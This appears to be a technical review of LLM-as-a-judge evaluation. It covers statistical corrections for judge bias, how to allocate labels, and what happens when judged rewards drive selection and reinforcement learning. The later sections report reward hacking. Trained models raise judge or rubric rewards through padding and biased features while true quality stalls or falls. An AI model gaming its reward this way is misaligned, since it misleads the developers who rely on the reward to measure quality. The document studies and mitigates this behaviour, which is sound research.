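Judge scores alone can't guarantee finding the best model. Ao and colleagues show that if a judge's bias can differ from model to model, every procedure that uses only judge scores has a case in which it picks the wrong model at least half the time.

The proof compares two possible worlds that differ only in the true quality of the outputs. In both, the judge gives a score of 1 to half of each model's outputs and 0 to the other half.

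| | Quality when the judge gives 0 | Quality when the judge gives 1 | True mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| World 1, model A | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| World 1, model B | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| World 2, model A | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| World 2, model B | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

The scores look the same in both worlds, so a procedure that uses only the scores must choose A with the same probability, p, in each. It is wrong with probability 1 − p in world 1 and p in world 2. At least one of these is one half or more, so the procedure's worst-case error rate is no lower than that of a coin toss.

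The theorem allows almost any bias, so it doesn't mean that judges misrank half of all models in practice. An evaluator who knew that two models' biases differed by less than 0.05 could trust a judged lead of 0.20, but would have to learn this from something other than the scores. In the example, one expert rating of an output by A with a judge score of 1 would be enough, because that output is worth 1.0 in world 1 and 0.8 in world 2. Real outputs vary more, so an evaluator needs dozens or hundreds of trusted labels.

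### Choosing outputs by their judge score

The second part of the theorem shows that the order can also be wrong, even with unlimited labels, if the evaluator sends experts the outputs with the most striking judge scores and then simply averages the experts' ratings.

Suppose experts rate every output with a judge score above 0.5 and one in ten of the rest. Both models' judge scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1. For model A, quality always equals the judge's score. The judge is badly wrong about model B, whose outputs are perfect if they score 0.5 or less and otherwise have a quality of 1 minus their score.

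| | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True mean | 0.50 | 0.625 |
| Average of the experts' ratings | 0.70 | 0.32 |
| Estimate after reweighting | 0.50 | 0.625 |

The experts made no mistakes here. Their average misleads because it contains too few of the low-scoring outputs, which happen to be B's best. The remedy is inverse propensity weighting, which divides each labelled error by the probability that the output would get a label:

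estimate of V(k) = mean of s + mean of (a/π)(y − s)

Here s is the judge's score, y is the expert's rating, π is the probability that an expert rates the output, and a is 1 if an expert rated it and 0 if not. Both means are taken over all of model k's outputs. A rating on an output that had a one-in-ten chance of being rated counts ten times, because it represents nine similar unrated outputs as well as itself. For B, the expert's rating is on average 0.75 above the judge's score in the lower half and 0.50 below it in the upper half. The mean correction is 0.125, which raises the judge's mean from 0.50 to 0.625.

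The evaluator has to record π, the probability of choosing each output for labeling, and no kind of output may have a probability of zero. The choice also can't depend on quality in ways that aren't recorded. For example, if editors only rate summaries that annoyed them, weighting by judge score won't correct the average. Large weights magnify noise, so the simplest plan is often to pick outputs at random with equal probability.

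### Correcting a pass rate

When a judge only passes or fails outputs, an evaluator can work backwards from its error rates. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to judges. Sensitivity, q₁, is the share of good outputs that the judge passes, and specificity, q₀, is the share of bad outputs that it fails. If a share θ of a model's outputs is good, the judge's pass rate is

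p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen estimate:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

The evaluator estimates q₁ and q₀ by comparing the judge's verdicts with trusted labels. If the judge does no better than chance, the denominator is zero and the judge's pass rate contains no information about quality.

A judge that does better than chance ranks two models in the right order if its error rates are the same for both. Suppose instead that the error rates differ, and that model A has a pass rate of 70 per cent and model B 74 per cent.

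| | Pass rate | Sensitivity | Specificity | Corrected with own error rates | Corrected with pooled error rates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| Model B | 0.74 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.70 |

Correcting each model separately gives 0.50/0.70 ≈ 0.71 for A and 0.34/0.55 ≈ 0.62 for B. The judge passes 40 per cent of B's bad outputs but only 20 per cent of A's, and using each model's own rates puts A ahead. The last column uses the averages of the two models' rates, 0.925 and 0.70, which leaves B ahead.

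Pooling labels across models can't correct the ranking, whatever the numbers are. With fixed error rates, the correction formula is a rising straight line, so it keeps every pair of models in the same order. Subtracting one average error from every model's score also leaves the order unchanged. Pooled labels can make the scores more accurate as percentages, but correcting a ranking requires labels for each model. For twenty models with 200 labels each, that means 4,000 labels.

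Error rates do seem to differ between pairs of models in practice. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared judges' verdicts with users' votes in Chatbot Arena for Claude Opus 4 against each of three rivals. When users preferred the rival, GPT-4o-mini agreed with them 74 per cent of the time for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 50 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 44 per cent for Qwen3-235B. Each figure comes from only about 20 to 27 votes and has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, so the true differences could be much smaller.

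### Subtracting the average error

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, doesn't need the error rates. It takes the judge's mean over all of a model's outputs and subtracts the judge's mean error on the labelled ones:

estimate of V(k) = mean judge score − mean of (judge score − trusted label)

This is the earlier identity V(k) = J(k) − b(k), with the bias estimated from a random sample. In the example, the judge's pass rate is 0.014 too low for A and 0.122 too high for B, so the method also gives 0.71 for A and 0.62 for B on average.

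Prediction-powered inference works for any numerical score. The Rogan–Gladen method can handle more than two grades, but five grades require 20 error rates and enough labels to estimate each one. Lee and colleagues tried six grades in a simulation with 1,000 items and 200 labels. The correction removed most of the judge's bias towards the middle grades, but the standard error for one of those grades rose from 3.4 items to 11.8.

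On pass-or-fail verdicts, where both methods apply, they differ in how much noise they add. Suppose that the evaluator has judged so many outputs that the only remaining noise comes from m randomly chosen labels. Then the variances are

labels alone: θ(1 − θ) / m

prediction-powered: [d − (p − θ)²] / m

Rogan–Gladen: [θq₁(1 − q₁) + (1 − θ)q₀(1 − q₀)] / [m(q₀ + q₁ − 1)²]

where d is the share of outputs on which judge and expert disagree. "Labels alone" means ignoring the judge and averaging the experts' verdicts.

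Chen and colleagues prove that the prediction-powered variance is smaller than the Rogan–Gladen variance unless the judge is perfect. One reason is that the Rogan–Gladen method uses the labels only to estimate error rates, and doesn't use the number of labelled outputs that were good, which is direct evidence about the model. It also divides by q₀ + q₁ − 1. For model B this is 0.55, which nearly doubles any error in the numerator.

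A tuned version called PPI++ improves on both. It starts from the experts' average and adds only part of what the judge suggests:

mean trusted label + λ × (judge's mean on all outputs − judge's mean on labelled outputs)

With λ = 0 the estimate uses only the trusted labels, and with λ = 1 it is ordinary prediction-powered inference. The best λ is about 0.68 for A and 0.67 for B. Chen and colleagues show that for pass-or-fail verdicts, no standard method has lower variance in large samples than PPI++ with the best λ. For scores with more levels, they recommend estimating the average expert rating at each judge score, because the relation between the two may not be linear.

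The table applies these formulas to A and B, whose true gap is 0.096. The last column gives the number of labels per model at which the gap reaches 1.96 standard errors, the usual threshold for statistical significance.

| Method | Standard error of the gap with 200 labels per model | Labels per model needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Labels alone | 0.047 | 184 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 0.056 | 260 |
| Prediction-powered | 0.039 | 124 |
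| PPI++ with the best λ | 0.036 | 107 |

Using the judge reduces the number of labels needed per model by 77 if the evaluator uses PPI++, but with the Rogan–Gladen method it would be better to ignore the judge. If the gap between the two models were half as large, each method would need about four times as many labels.

The variances of these methods differ widely when the judge is weak. If half of a model's outputs are good and the judge has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.6, the variance is 0.25/m for labels alone, 0.40/m for prediction-powered inference and 6/m for Rogan–Gladen. PPI++ gives 0.24/m, because it reduces λ until the judge has little effect on the estimate.

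### When correcting makes a ranking worse

On real comparisons, the judges have often been too weak to reduce the number of trusted labels needed. Chen and colleagues took 10 per cent of the users' votes on each pair of models as trusted labels and built 90 per cent intervals for the win rate. The average width was 0.27 to 0.30 for PPI++ and the methods equivalent to it, 0.35 to 0.44 for ordinary prediction-powered inference, and 0.76 to 0.96 for Rogan–Gladen. By the usual formula, the 41 to 49 labels alone would have given narrower intervals, 0.24 to 0.26 wide. But intervals from the judges' raw verdicts alone never contained the true win rate for three of the six combinations of judge and model pair.

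Lee and colleagues found something similar with seven judges on other Arena data. None was accurate enough for the Rogan–Gladen estimate to have a lower variance than the human votes alone, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. To meet this condition, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs both to reach about 0.85, even in the most favourable case, where half of the outputs are good. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, so the result depends on the task as well as the judge.

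They also tested whether the correction recovers a ranking of six models by win rate in Chatbot Arena. They split the data at random 100 times and used 10 per cent of the votes as labels, except where the table shows a different percentage.

| Judge | Raw ranking exactly right | Corrected ranking exactly right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 37% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | 86% | 46% |
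| GPT-4.1, with 40% of votes as labels | 61% | 75% |

The correction helped the two judges that nearly always ranked at least one pair of models in the wrong order. GPT-4.1 usually ranked the models correctly without it, and for that judge the correction added more error from noise than it removed from bias. The two closest models had win rates of 0.358 and 0.300, so a small error was enough to swap them.

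With four times as many labels, the corrected ranking from GPT-4.1 was right 75 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for the raw ranking. The raw ranking had been right 86 per cent of the time with the smaller set of labels. It fell partly because the extra labels were taken from the test set, which left fewer comparisons for the judge. An evaluator can have the judge score the labelled outputs too, so 86 per cent may be the fairer figure to compare with 75.

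As a rough rule, correcting the gap between two models reduces its typical error only when the difference between their biases is larger than the standard error of the correction. In the example with A and B, the biases differ by 0.136 and the prediction-powered standard error is 0.039, so correcting is worthwhile. If the biases differed by only 0.02, correcting would usually increase the error. The evaluator can only estimate this difference, and the estimate is as noisy as the correction itself, which is a reason to correct partially or to use a check such as the trusted-anchor gate.

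### Where to put the labels

Labels are most useful where the judge's errors vary most. Ao and colleagues show that, for a fixed number of labels, the best probability of labelling an output is proportional to the square root of the judge's average squared error on outputs of that kind. If the average squared error is 0.25 on court rulings and 0.05 on match reports, experts should check a ruling about 2.24 (√5) times as often as a match report. The evaluator then reweights the labels by the recorded probabilities, as before.

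In a simulation with two such groups, this plan cost 21.2 per cent less than labelling at random when the error sizes were known in advance, and 7.8 per cent less when the program had to learn them from the labels. The savings were larger in another simulation, where an expert label cost 20 times as much as a judge score and the average cost of finding the best of four models fell from that of 1,552 judge scores to that of 809.

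The best labeling plan is different for the Rogan–Gladen method, which needs separate labels on good and bad outputs. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about ten of each, then collecting more of whichever kind contributes more uncertainty. But an expert has to read an output before anyone knows whether it is good. Evaluators can choose outputs by the judge's verdict instead, but that distorts the estimated error rates unless they correct for this by reweighting.

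An evaluator who only wants to find the best model can also use fewer labels on models that are clearly behind. PP-LUCB, an algorithm from Ao and colleagues, keeps a confidence interval around each model's corrected average. At every step it tests the current leader and the rival whose interval has the highest upper end, and it stops once the leader's interval lies entirely above all the others. Checking ordinary confidence intervals repeatedly until a difference looks significant would often end the test on a fluke, so PP-LUCB uses wider intervals that hold at every step simultaneously.

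Ao and colleagues tested it on three tasks. In the first, they used it to choose among three ways of assigning priorities to customer support tickets, with labels on about 10 per cent of the evaluations, and it found the best one in all 40 runs. This was an easy case because all three were about equally accurate and differed in score mainly through a penalty for long replies, which a program could have calculated without a judge.

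On MT-Bench, with human verdicts as labels, the algorithm identified GPT-4 as the best of six models in only 32 per cent of 40 runs, compared with the 17 per cent expected from guessing. Ao and colleagues attribute the low rate to small gaps between the top models and to differences in how the judge and humans weigh aspects of an answer.

The third task compared six ways of running a support queue, two of which tied for best. The algorithm chose one of these two in 75 per cent of runs when it labelled 6 per cent of the evaluations, and in 85 per cent when it labelled half. The two led the next group by only about 0.015. The algorithm never reached the certainty it required, so every run used all 500 permitted evaluations and then chose the leading option.

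### Calibrating one judge against another

Landesberg and Narayan report much better results with few labels. Their method, Causal Judge Evaluation, fits a curve that translates judge scores into trusted scores. The curve need not be straight, but a higher judge score never translates into a lower trusted score. A further step can adjust for properties such as length. The evaluator fits the curve to one system's outputs, applies it to the others and averages the results for each system. Unlike a straight line, a curve can change the order of two models whose scores are distributed differently. The adjustment for length can also change the order.

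They tested the method on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena with five systems, one of them deliberately unhelpful. With trusted labels on 5 per cent of the prompts, the method put 99 per cent of pairs of systems in the right order. The average across all the sample sizes and labelled shares they tried was 94 per cent. The 95 per cent intervals from raw judge scores missed the true value in all 50 repetitions, while the corrected intervals missed it about 5 per cent of the time. These misses reflect errors in the level of the scores, not in the ranking of the systems.

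The trusted labels were GPT-5's scores, not human ratings, so the experiment shows that a cheap judge plus about 250 labels can reproduce the ranking of an expensive judge. If GPT-5 favours long or confident answers, the calibrated scores will have the same bias, and the 99 per cent figure will be just as high.

The reported saving also depends on which outputs get labels. A GPT-5 label cost 16 times as much as a score from the cheap judge, so if a cheap score costs 1 unit, labelling all five systems' outputs would cost 80 units per prompt. Scoring all five with the cheap judge and labelling 5 per cent of one system's outputs would cost an average of 5.8 units, which matches the 14-fold saving that Landesberg and Narayan report. Labelling 5 per cent of every system's outputs would raise the cost to 9 units and reduce the saving to about ninefold.

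The curve may fit one system and not another, so the evaluator needs to label a few outputs from every system. Landesberg and Narayan recommend an audit that uses these labels to test whether the curve's average prediction error for each system is zero. The unhelpful system, whose quality the curve overestimated by 0.31, failed this audit, and the other three passed. When a system fails, Landesberg and Narayan either refit the curve with the new labels or decline to state the system's value.

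An error of 0.31 is easy to detect. If the prediction errors have a standard deviation of 0.2 and the evaluator labels 50 outputs, the standard error is 0.028. The audit would then detect an average error of 0.04 only about 29 per cent of the time, even though an error of that size could reverse the ranking of two close models. Detecting it 80 per cent of the time would take about 196 labels per system. Passing the audit therefore rules out large differences in bias but is only weak evidence against the small ones that matter among close competitors.

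Landesberg and Narayan also tried to evaluate systems from one system's stored outputs, without generating new ones. The method uses the same kind of weighting as for selected labels, except that π is now the probability that the logged system would write a particular text. A standard version ordered only 38 per cent of the pairs correctly and an improved version 47 per cent, where guessing would get about 50. The weights fail because two systems rarely write the same kind of answer often enough. An evaluator can set the probability that an output is chosen for labelling and keep it well above zero, but cannot set the probability that a language model will write a given summary.

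### Labels from the wrong outputs or the wrong people

All these corrections can fail if the labelled outputs differ from the ones under evaluation. An evaluator might reuse last year's labels, from when the models were worse. Lee and colleagues simulated such a mismatch with a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, and a model whose outputs are good 50 per cent of the time. The table applies the formulas to the same judge and model, assuming unlimited data, for labelled sets with different shares of good outputs.

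| Good outputs in the labelled set | Labels alone | Prediction-powered | PPI++ | Rogan–Gladen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.50 |

Only Rogan–Gladen always gives the true value of 0.50, because the judge's error rates are all it uses from the labelled set. PPI++ is the most precise method when the labels are a random sample, but here it is more biased than ordinary prediction-powered inference because it relies more on the labels' own average. PPI++ is the better choice when each model has fresh, random labels, but Rogan–Gladen is safer with old labels, provided that the judge's error rates on good and bad outputs haven't changed.

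That condition can also fail. If the judge passes long bad summaries more often than short ones, its specificity will drop when models start to write longer summaries. Lee and colleagues suggest estimating the error rates separately for groups such as short and long outputs and combining the results. Multicalibration, an idea from research on algorithmic fairness, goes further by requiring predictions to be right on average within many overlapping groups at once. For a ranking, those groups would have to include the individual models, and each additional group needs its own labels.

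The people who provide the labels may also differ from the people whose opinion matters. Guerdan and colleagues (2025), cited by Landesberg and Narayan, study judges prompted to answer as a person from a particular demographic group. They use doubly robust methods, which combine predictions with weights and give the right answer in large samples if either is right.

Suppose half of a newspaper's readers are over 40, but only 20 per cent of the raters are. When the judge answers as each kind of reader, it rates the summaries 0.05 higher than younger raters do and 0.15 higher than older raters do. The average error is 0.07 among the raters but 0.10 for the readership. Weighting each younger rater by 0.5/0.8 and each older rater by 0.5/0.2 gives the correct 0.10. Wrong weights would do no harm if the judge imitated both groups perfectly, because all the errors would be zero. The method offers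 no protection if the judge imitates badly and the weights are also wrong. It also can't help when the raters within a group are unusual in some way that nobody recorded, such as being paid by the hour.

### When the experts are wrong

A more basic objection is that trusted labels contain errors too. Lee and colleagues assume that people agree or settle their disagreements by a fixed procedure, and Ao and colleagues acknowledge that reviewers may vary or favour certain writing styles. If e(k) is the average amount by which the labels overrate model k, every correction described here converges on V(k) + e(k), even with unlimited labels on randomly chosen outputs. Like a judge's bias, the experts' bias can reverse the order of two models if it favours the worse one by more than the difference in their quality.

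Random labelling mistakes are fairly harmless. If experts misclassify 10 per cent of outputs at random, at the same rate for good and bad ones, A's true value of 0.714 becomes 0.671 and B's 0.618 becomes 0.595, so the gap shrinks by a fifth but the order stays the same. Mistakes that favour one model are more dangerous. Raters who don't read the source article will miss invented facts, so they will overrate a fluent model that invents more of them. If that raises B's average by more than 0.096 relative to A's, the correction will put B first, however many labels the evaluator collects. Crowd workers and experts disagreed so much on SummEval that the choice between them could change the corrected ranking.

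To estimate an average, it is usually better to rate more outputs once than fewer outputs several times, even when raters disagree. Let v be the variance of the judge's error from one output to the next and u the variance of a single rater's noise. With 200 ratings, the estimated average has a variance of (v + u)/200 if 200 outputs are rated once, and (2v + u)/200 if 100 outputs are rated twice. The single ratings are always at least as good if the evaluator assigns raters at random. Some double ratings are still useful for measuring how much raters disagree and whether they disagree more about one model than another, but they can't reveal a preference that all the raters share.

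## What happens when the judged reward is used to select or train

The corrections described so far apply to outputs that a model has already written. Developers also use judges to select which output a user sees and to train models. A judge that ranks fixed outputs well can fail at both tasks, because selection and training favour outputs that the judge overrates as well as good ones.

To see why, write the judged reward of one output as

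r = q + b + e

where q is its target quality, b is the amount by which the judge consistently overrates outputs of that kind, and e is noise that would change if the judge scored the output again. Averaged over all of a model's outputs, b gives the model-specific bias b(k), and e disappears.

Suppose a model drafts n summaries of an article and a program keeps the one with the highest reward, which is called best-of-n selection. Suppose also that q, b and e vary independently of one another across the drafts and are normally distributed, with standard deviations of 0.10, 0.08 and 0.06. Each part then contributes to the increase in reward in proportion to its variance.

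| | Increase in reward | From quality | From bias | From noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best of 4 | 0.146 | 0.073 | 0.047 | 0.026 |
| Best of 16 | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.080 | 0.045 |

Scoring the chosen summaries again removes the noise but not the bias. If one model submits the best of four drafts and another submits single drafts that are better by 0.03, the judge will still rank the first model higher.

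The proportions stay constant here only because the distributions are normal. Suppose instead that one draft summary in 50 has a feature that adds 0.5 to its score without making the summary better. A set of four drafts would contain at least one with the feature for 8 per cent of articles, and a set of 64 would for 73 per cent. Since 0.5 outweighs most differences in quality, drafts would be chosen for that feature more often as the sets grew.

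In training, unlike in selection, the noise largely averages out over many updates. Quality and bias remain, and the model can learn to increase either. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) uses the same three-part equation and defines reward hacking as a rise in average bias while average quality stays flat or falls.

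### Choosing one of four answers

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* tested selection on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, with four answers to each. All four came from Llama models, two of them from the same model with the same instructions. GPT-5 scored every answer from 0 to 100, and the study compared GPT-5's choices with the dataset's reference scores.

The judge's scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores across all answers, but at only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Differences between prompts accounted for 74 per cent of the variance in the judge's scores and 81 per cent in the reference scores. Much of the overall agreement was therefore only about which prompts get good answers.

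The study measures a judge's usefulness by its recovery, which is the judge's improvement over random choice divided by the improvement from always choosing the best answer. If four answers have qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68, random choice averages 0.74, and a judge averaging 0.78 would recover about a quarter of the possible gain. GPT-5 recovered 21.0 per cent and chose the best answer 31.6 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for random choice.

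Ties were part of the problem. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores and gave both answers the same score in 67 per cent of comparisons. For 99 per cent of prompts, at least two answers shared the top score, so the final choice was partly random.

In a smaller test on 7,000 pairs, the same judge was given both answers together and picked the better one. Ties fell from 59.8 to 3.9 per cent, and recovery rose from 21.1 to 61.2 per cent. Both recovery figures are somewhat inflated because 500 of the pairs included a deliberately unhelpful answer. But GPT-5 chose correctly in 78.5 per cent of the cases where its separate scores had been tied and the reference had a preference, so it could often distinguish between answers it had scored equally.

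This improvement did not carry over to choosing among four answers by comparing every pair. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, pairwise comparison recovered 12.3 per cent of the possible gain on 100 prompts, while scoring each answer separately recovered 26.2 per cent. With GPT-5, on 40 prompts, the figures were 68.6 and 79.8 per cent. The samples are small, but the results are a reason to test a judge on the exact kind of choice it will make.

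Recovery varied widely between judges. On a sample of 500 prompts, GPT-5.2 recovered 69.4 per cent, Claude Sonnet 4 47.7 per cent and Llama-3.3-70B 18.6 per cent. Recovery also depended on which answers were compared. Adding the unhelpful answers to the main test raised GPT-5's overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82 and its recovery to 67.2 per cent. A validation set with some obviously bad answers can therefore make a judge look far better at choosing between close candidates than it is.

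Calibration with a rising curve, as in the basic version of Causal Judge Evaluation, can't improve these choices because it keeps the answers in the same order. It raised the overall correlation of five judges by about 23 per cent on average but lowered their recovery by only 0.3 percentage points.

### Predicting how much human ratings will improve

A developer with human ratings of a few hundred summaries might want to predict how much selection by a judge would help. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, derive a formula for predicting this when the selection is mild. They weight each summary in proportion to e^(tr), where r is the judge's score. At t = 0 all summaries count equally, and as t rises, those with high scores count for more. They measure the strength of the selection by d, the Kullback–Leibler divergence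 of these weights from equal weights. At d = 0.10, the weighted average of the judge's scores is about 0.45 standard deviations above the plain average.

For small t, average quality rises by about t × Cov(q, r), and d is about t² × Var(r)/2. Solving the second expression for t and substituting it into the first gives the leading term of

gain in quality ≈ A√d + Bd, with A = √2 × Cov(q, r) / SD(r)

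If the noise is unrelated to quality, Cov(q, r) equals Var(q) + Cov(q, b). A bias unrelated to quality therefore reduces the gain by making the judge's scores more variable. A bias towards worse summaries also reduces the covariance, and if it is strong enough, A becomes negative and even mild selection lowers quality. When A is positive and B is negative, the second term makes the gain start to level off as selection gets stronger.

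Choi and colleagues estimated A and B from 30 per cent of the SummEval summaries and predicted the gain on the rest. With GPT-4o as the judge, selection at d = 0.10 raised the average human rating by 0.068 points. The predictions were off by 0.012 on average, or by 0.017 without the second term. A prediction that used the spread of the two sets of scores but ignored how they were related was off by 0.151, more than twice the gain. Some flexible curves fitted to the same ratings were about as accurate as the formula, so the formula's main advantage is that it separates the causes.

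The main tests stopped at d = 0.10 and a few went up to 0.20, which is still mild. Choosing the better of two summaries corresponds to a d of about 0.19, and choosing the best of four to about 0.64. The weights also apply across articles, so some of the gain may come from favouring articles that are easy to summarise, which a system that has to summarise every article can't do.

Choi and colleagues also trained a language model with 3 billion parameters on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Its average gain was 0.021, about half the 0.042 that ideal reweighting would have produced at the same d. A separate scoring model measured this gain, so the result doesn't show how people would have rated the answers.

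### Training with a rubric as the reward

Selection can only choose among outputs a model already writes, while training can make rare outputs common. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) compared the two using reward models instead of prompted judges. Reward models are networks trained on preference data to output a score. The researchers measured quality with two larger reward models, which had helped to produce the preference data but did not set the reward in these training runs. Between 41 and 66 per cent of the gain in the training reward was not reflected in the larger models' scores, which levelled off but hardly fell. In one of the four combinations of language model and reward model, a single presentation feature accounted for 35 per cent of that part of the gain after training, but none of it under best-of-n selection.

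*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* found similar gaps with prompted judges. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, using either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B to check each answer against a rubric. In this kind of training, the model writes several answers to a prompt, and each update makes answers with above-average rewards more likely.

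A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 provided the independent measure. Every 25 steps, the researchers took the criteria for which the model had just started to get credit and calculated the share, by weight, that all three panel members rejected.

| Training judge | Medical | Science |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

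These figures are conservative because a single vote from the panel was enough to count a credit as correct. On HealthBench, the medical model trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. The one trained with GPT-OSS-120B was still improving at the end.

Using the more accurate judge did not fix the problems with the rubric, however. For the medical model trained with GPT-OSS-120B, the panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8 per cent of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78.4 per cent when it judged overall quality without the rubric. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 2.91 for conciseness and 1.02 for overall quality. About 90 per cent of the rubric's weight went to criteria that an answer could meet by including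 something, and only 9 per cent went to correctness or to leaving things out, so the model could raise its reward by adding material.

The gap between a perfectly applied rubric and target quality, F(k) − V(k) in the earlier equation, caused this ranking reversal. This conclusion still depends on language models being right about overall quality, and the researchers checked the panel against human experts only on verdicts about single criteria. They also trained each model only once, so they couldn't measure how much the results vary between runs.

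Wang, Hao and colleagues added a bias to the reward deliberately so that they could observe its effect. They trained Qwen3-4B on a judge's ordinary score plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever a second judge detected a chosen feature, and they tracked the ordinary score separately. The bonus is large, given that they counted an ordinary score above 0.5 as success. In six of eight settings, the total reward kept rising while the ordinary score levelled off or fell. In the other two, the model may have produced the feature too rarely to learn that it increased the reward.

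The model found the bonus sooner when the feature was more common in good answers. It took 68 to 116 steps when the feature was about equally common in good and bad answers early in training, and more than 450 when it was much rarer in good ones. With only six cases, the pattern is only suggestive, but it makes sense. Training reinforces a feature that often accompanies quality, and that association also makes the feature harder to recognise as a bias.

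The three models that exploited a bonus also did worse on separate benchmarks than the model trained on the ordinary score. On an instruction-following test, ordinary training raised the score from 31.7 to 33.3, while the three models scored between 23.7 and 27.3. On HealthBench, ordinary training raised the score from 42.8 to 47.4, while the three scored 36.1, 43.2 and 44.4. The last two still did slightly better than the untrained model, so reward hacking can coexist with some real improvement.

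### Hiding part of the rubric

When the rubric never changes, a shortcut that satisfies one criterion earns a reward at every training step. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) removes a random 30 or 50 per cent of the criteria from the reward at each step. All answers to the same prompt are scored on the same reduced rubric, so their rewards remain comparable. The judge still checks the full rubric in one call, so the method needs no extra compute.

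The proposed explanation is that dropout makes the reward for relying on one criterion less predictable. Let δ_k be an answer's result on criterion k minus the average result of the answers in its group. If each criterion is dropped with probability f, the answer's expected advantage over the group is simply multiplied by 1 − f, but its variance is

f(1 − f) Σ w_k² δ_k²

Suppose all weights are 1. One answer beats its group by 1 on a single criterion, and another beats it by 0.25 on each of four, so both have a total advantage of 1. With f = 0.5, both have an expected advantage of 0.5, but the standard deviation is 0.5 for the first and 0.25 for the second. Noisier rewards slow learning, which should favour broad improvements over a shortcut. Yang and colleagues present this as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

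They trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge from another company, scored the models' answers to questions from separate benchmarks. Without dropout, the largest medical model's score from Claude peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and then fell, while its score from GPT-4o-mini climbed to 72 per cent. The gap between the judges' scores widened from 29 to as much as 44 percentage points. The table compares the largest models with and without dropout. Its last two columns are averages over steps 400 to 600.

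| Training | Claude's score at its peak | Claude's score late in training | Gap between the judges late in training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medical, full rubric | 31.2 | 28.2 | 40.3 |
| Medical, about half dropped | 31.5 | 30.1 | 38.4 |
| Science, full rubric | 67.5 | 50.4 | 37.2 |
| Science, about half dropped | 69.8 | 57.4 | 29.5 |

Dropout mostly slowed the decline after the peak. The gap between the judges remained large, and stopping the medical training at step 240 would have given a better model than continuing with dropout. The largest gain on the medical benchmark was 3.0 points, for a smaller model, and the smallest model gained nothing when half of the criteria were dropped. Each condition had only one training run.

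Dropout works less well when criteria are near-duplicates. If three criteria measure the same thing and each has a 50 per cent chance of being dropped independently, all three are dropped together only 12.5 per cent of the time. Dropping similar criteria as a block raises this to 50 per cent, and Yang and colleagues report better scores from Claude when they did this. Dropout still cannot reward a quality that is not in the rubric.

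The training judge's score can't show when to stop training, because it keeps rising past the peak. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* proposes a signal that needs no other judge. The model writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and a program compares how likely the model is to write those answers with and without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the model learns what the rubric asks for. In all four main runs, this signal reached its best value within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's scores.

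### The trained model's place in a ranking

A model trained against a judge has an advantage when the same judge ranks it. Suppose training raises model A's true quality from 0.60 to 0.68 and its judged reward from 0.60 to 0.80. Model B, which never trained against this judge, has a true quality and a judged reward of 0.74. The judge ranks A ahead by 0.06, although B is better by 0.06. A judge that shared none of this 0.12 bias toward A would rank the models correctly, but one that shared half of it would score them equally. Changing the judge therefore corrects the ranking only if the new judge's preferences are different enough.

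There is strong evidence that a model has an advantage under the judge it was trained on, since all the training studies found large gaps between the training reward and a separate measure of quality. The evidence that this advantage extends to similar judges is less direct. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as many wrong credits as GPT-OSS-120B, but the two judges made nearly the same mix of mistakes. If judges tend to make the same kinds of mistake, some of what a model learns from one should also work on another.

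Arena-Hard scores give a possible example. In experiments by Wang, Hao and colleagues, the model with the lowest instruction-following score (23.7) scored 10.5 on Arena-Hard. The model trained on the ordinary reward followed instructions much better but scored 8.5. The researchers suspect that the Arena-Hard judge shares some of the preferences that the first model learned to exploit. They didn't test this, and the untrained model scored 10.3, so ordinary training may instead have made the model worse at Arena-Hard.

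Other results suggest that part of the advantage is specific to one judge. Wang, Du and colleagues trained language models against two reward models that were equally accurate on test data. The trained models behaved very differently on factual questions, each in the way its own reward model scored highly. Before optimisation, the reward models also favoured text from language models in their own family by 0.11 to 0.14 standard deviations, but optimisation didn't widen this preference.

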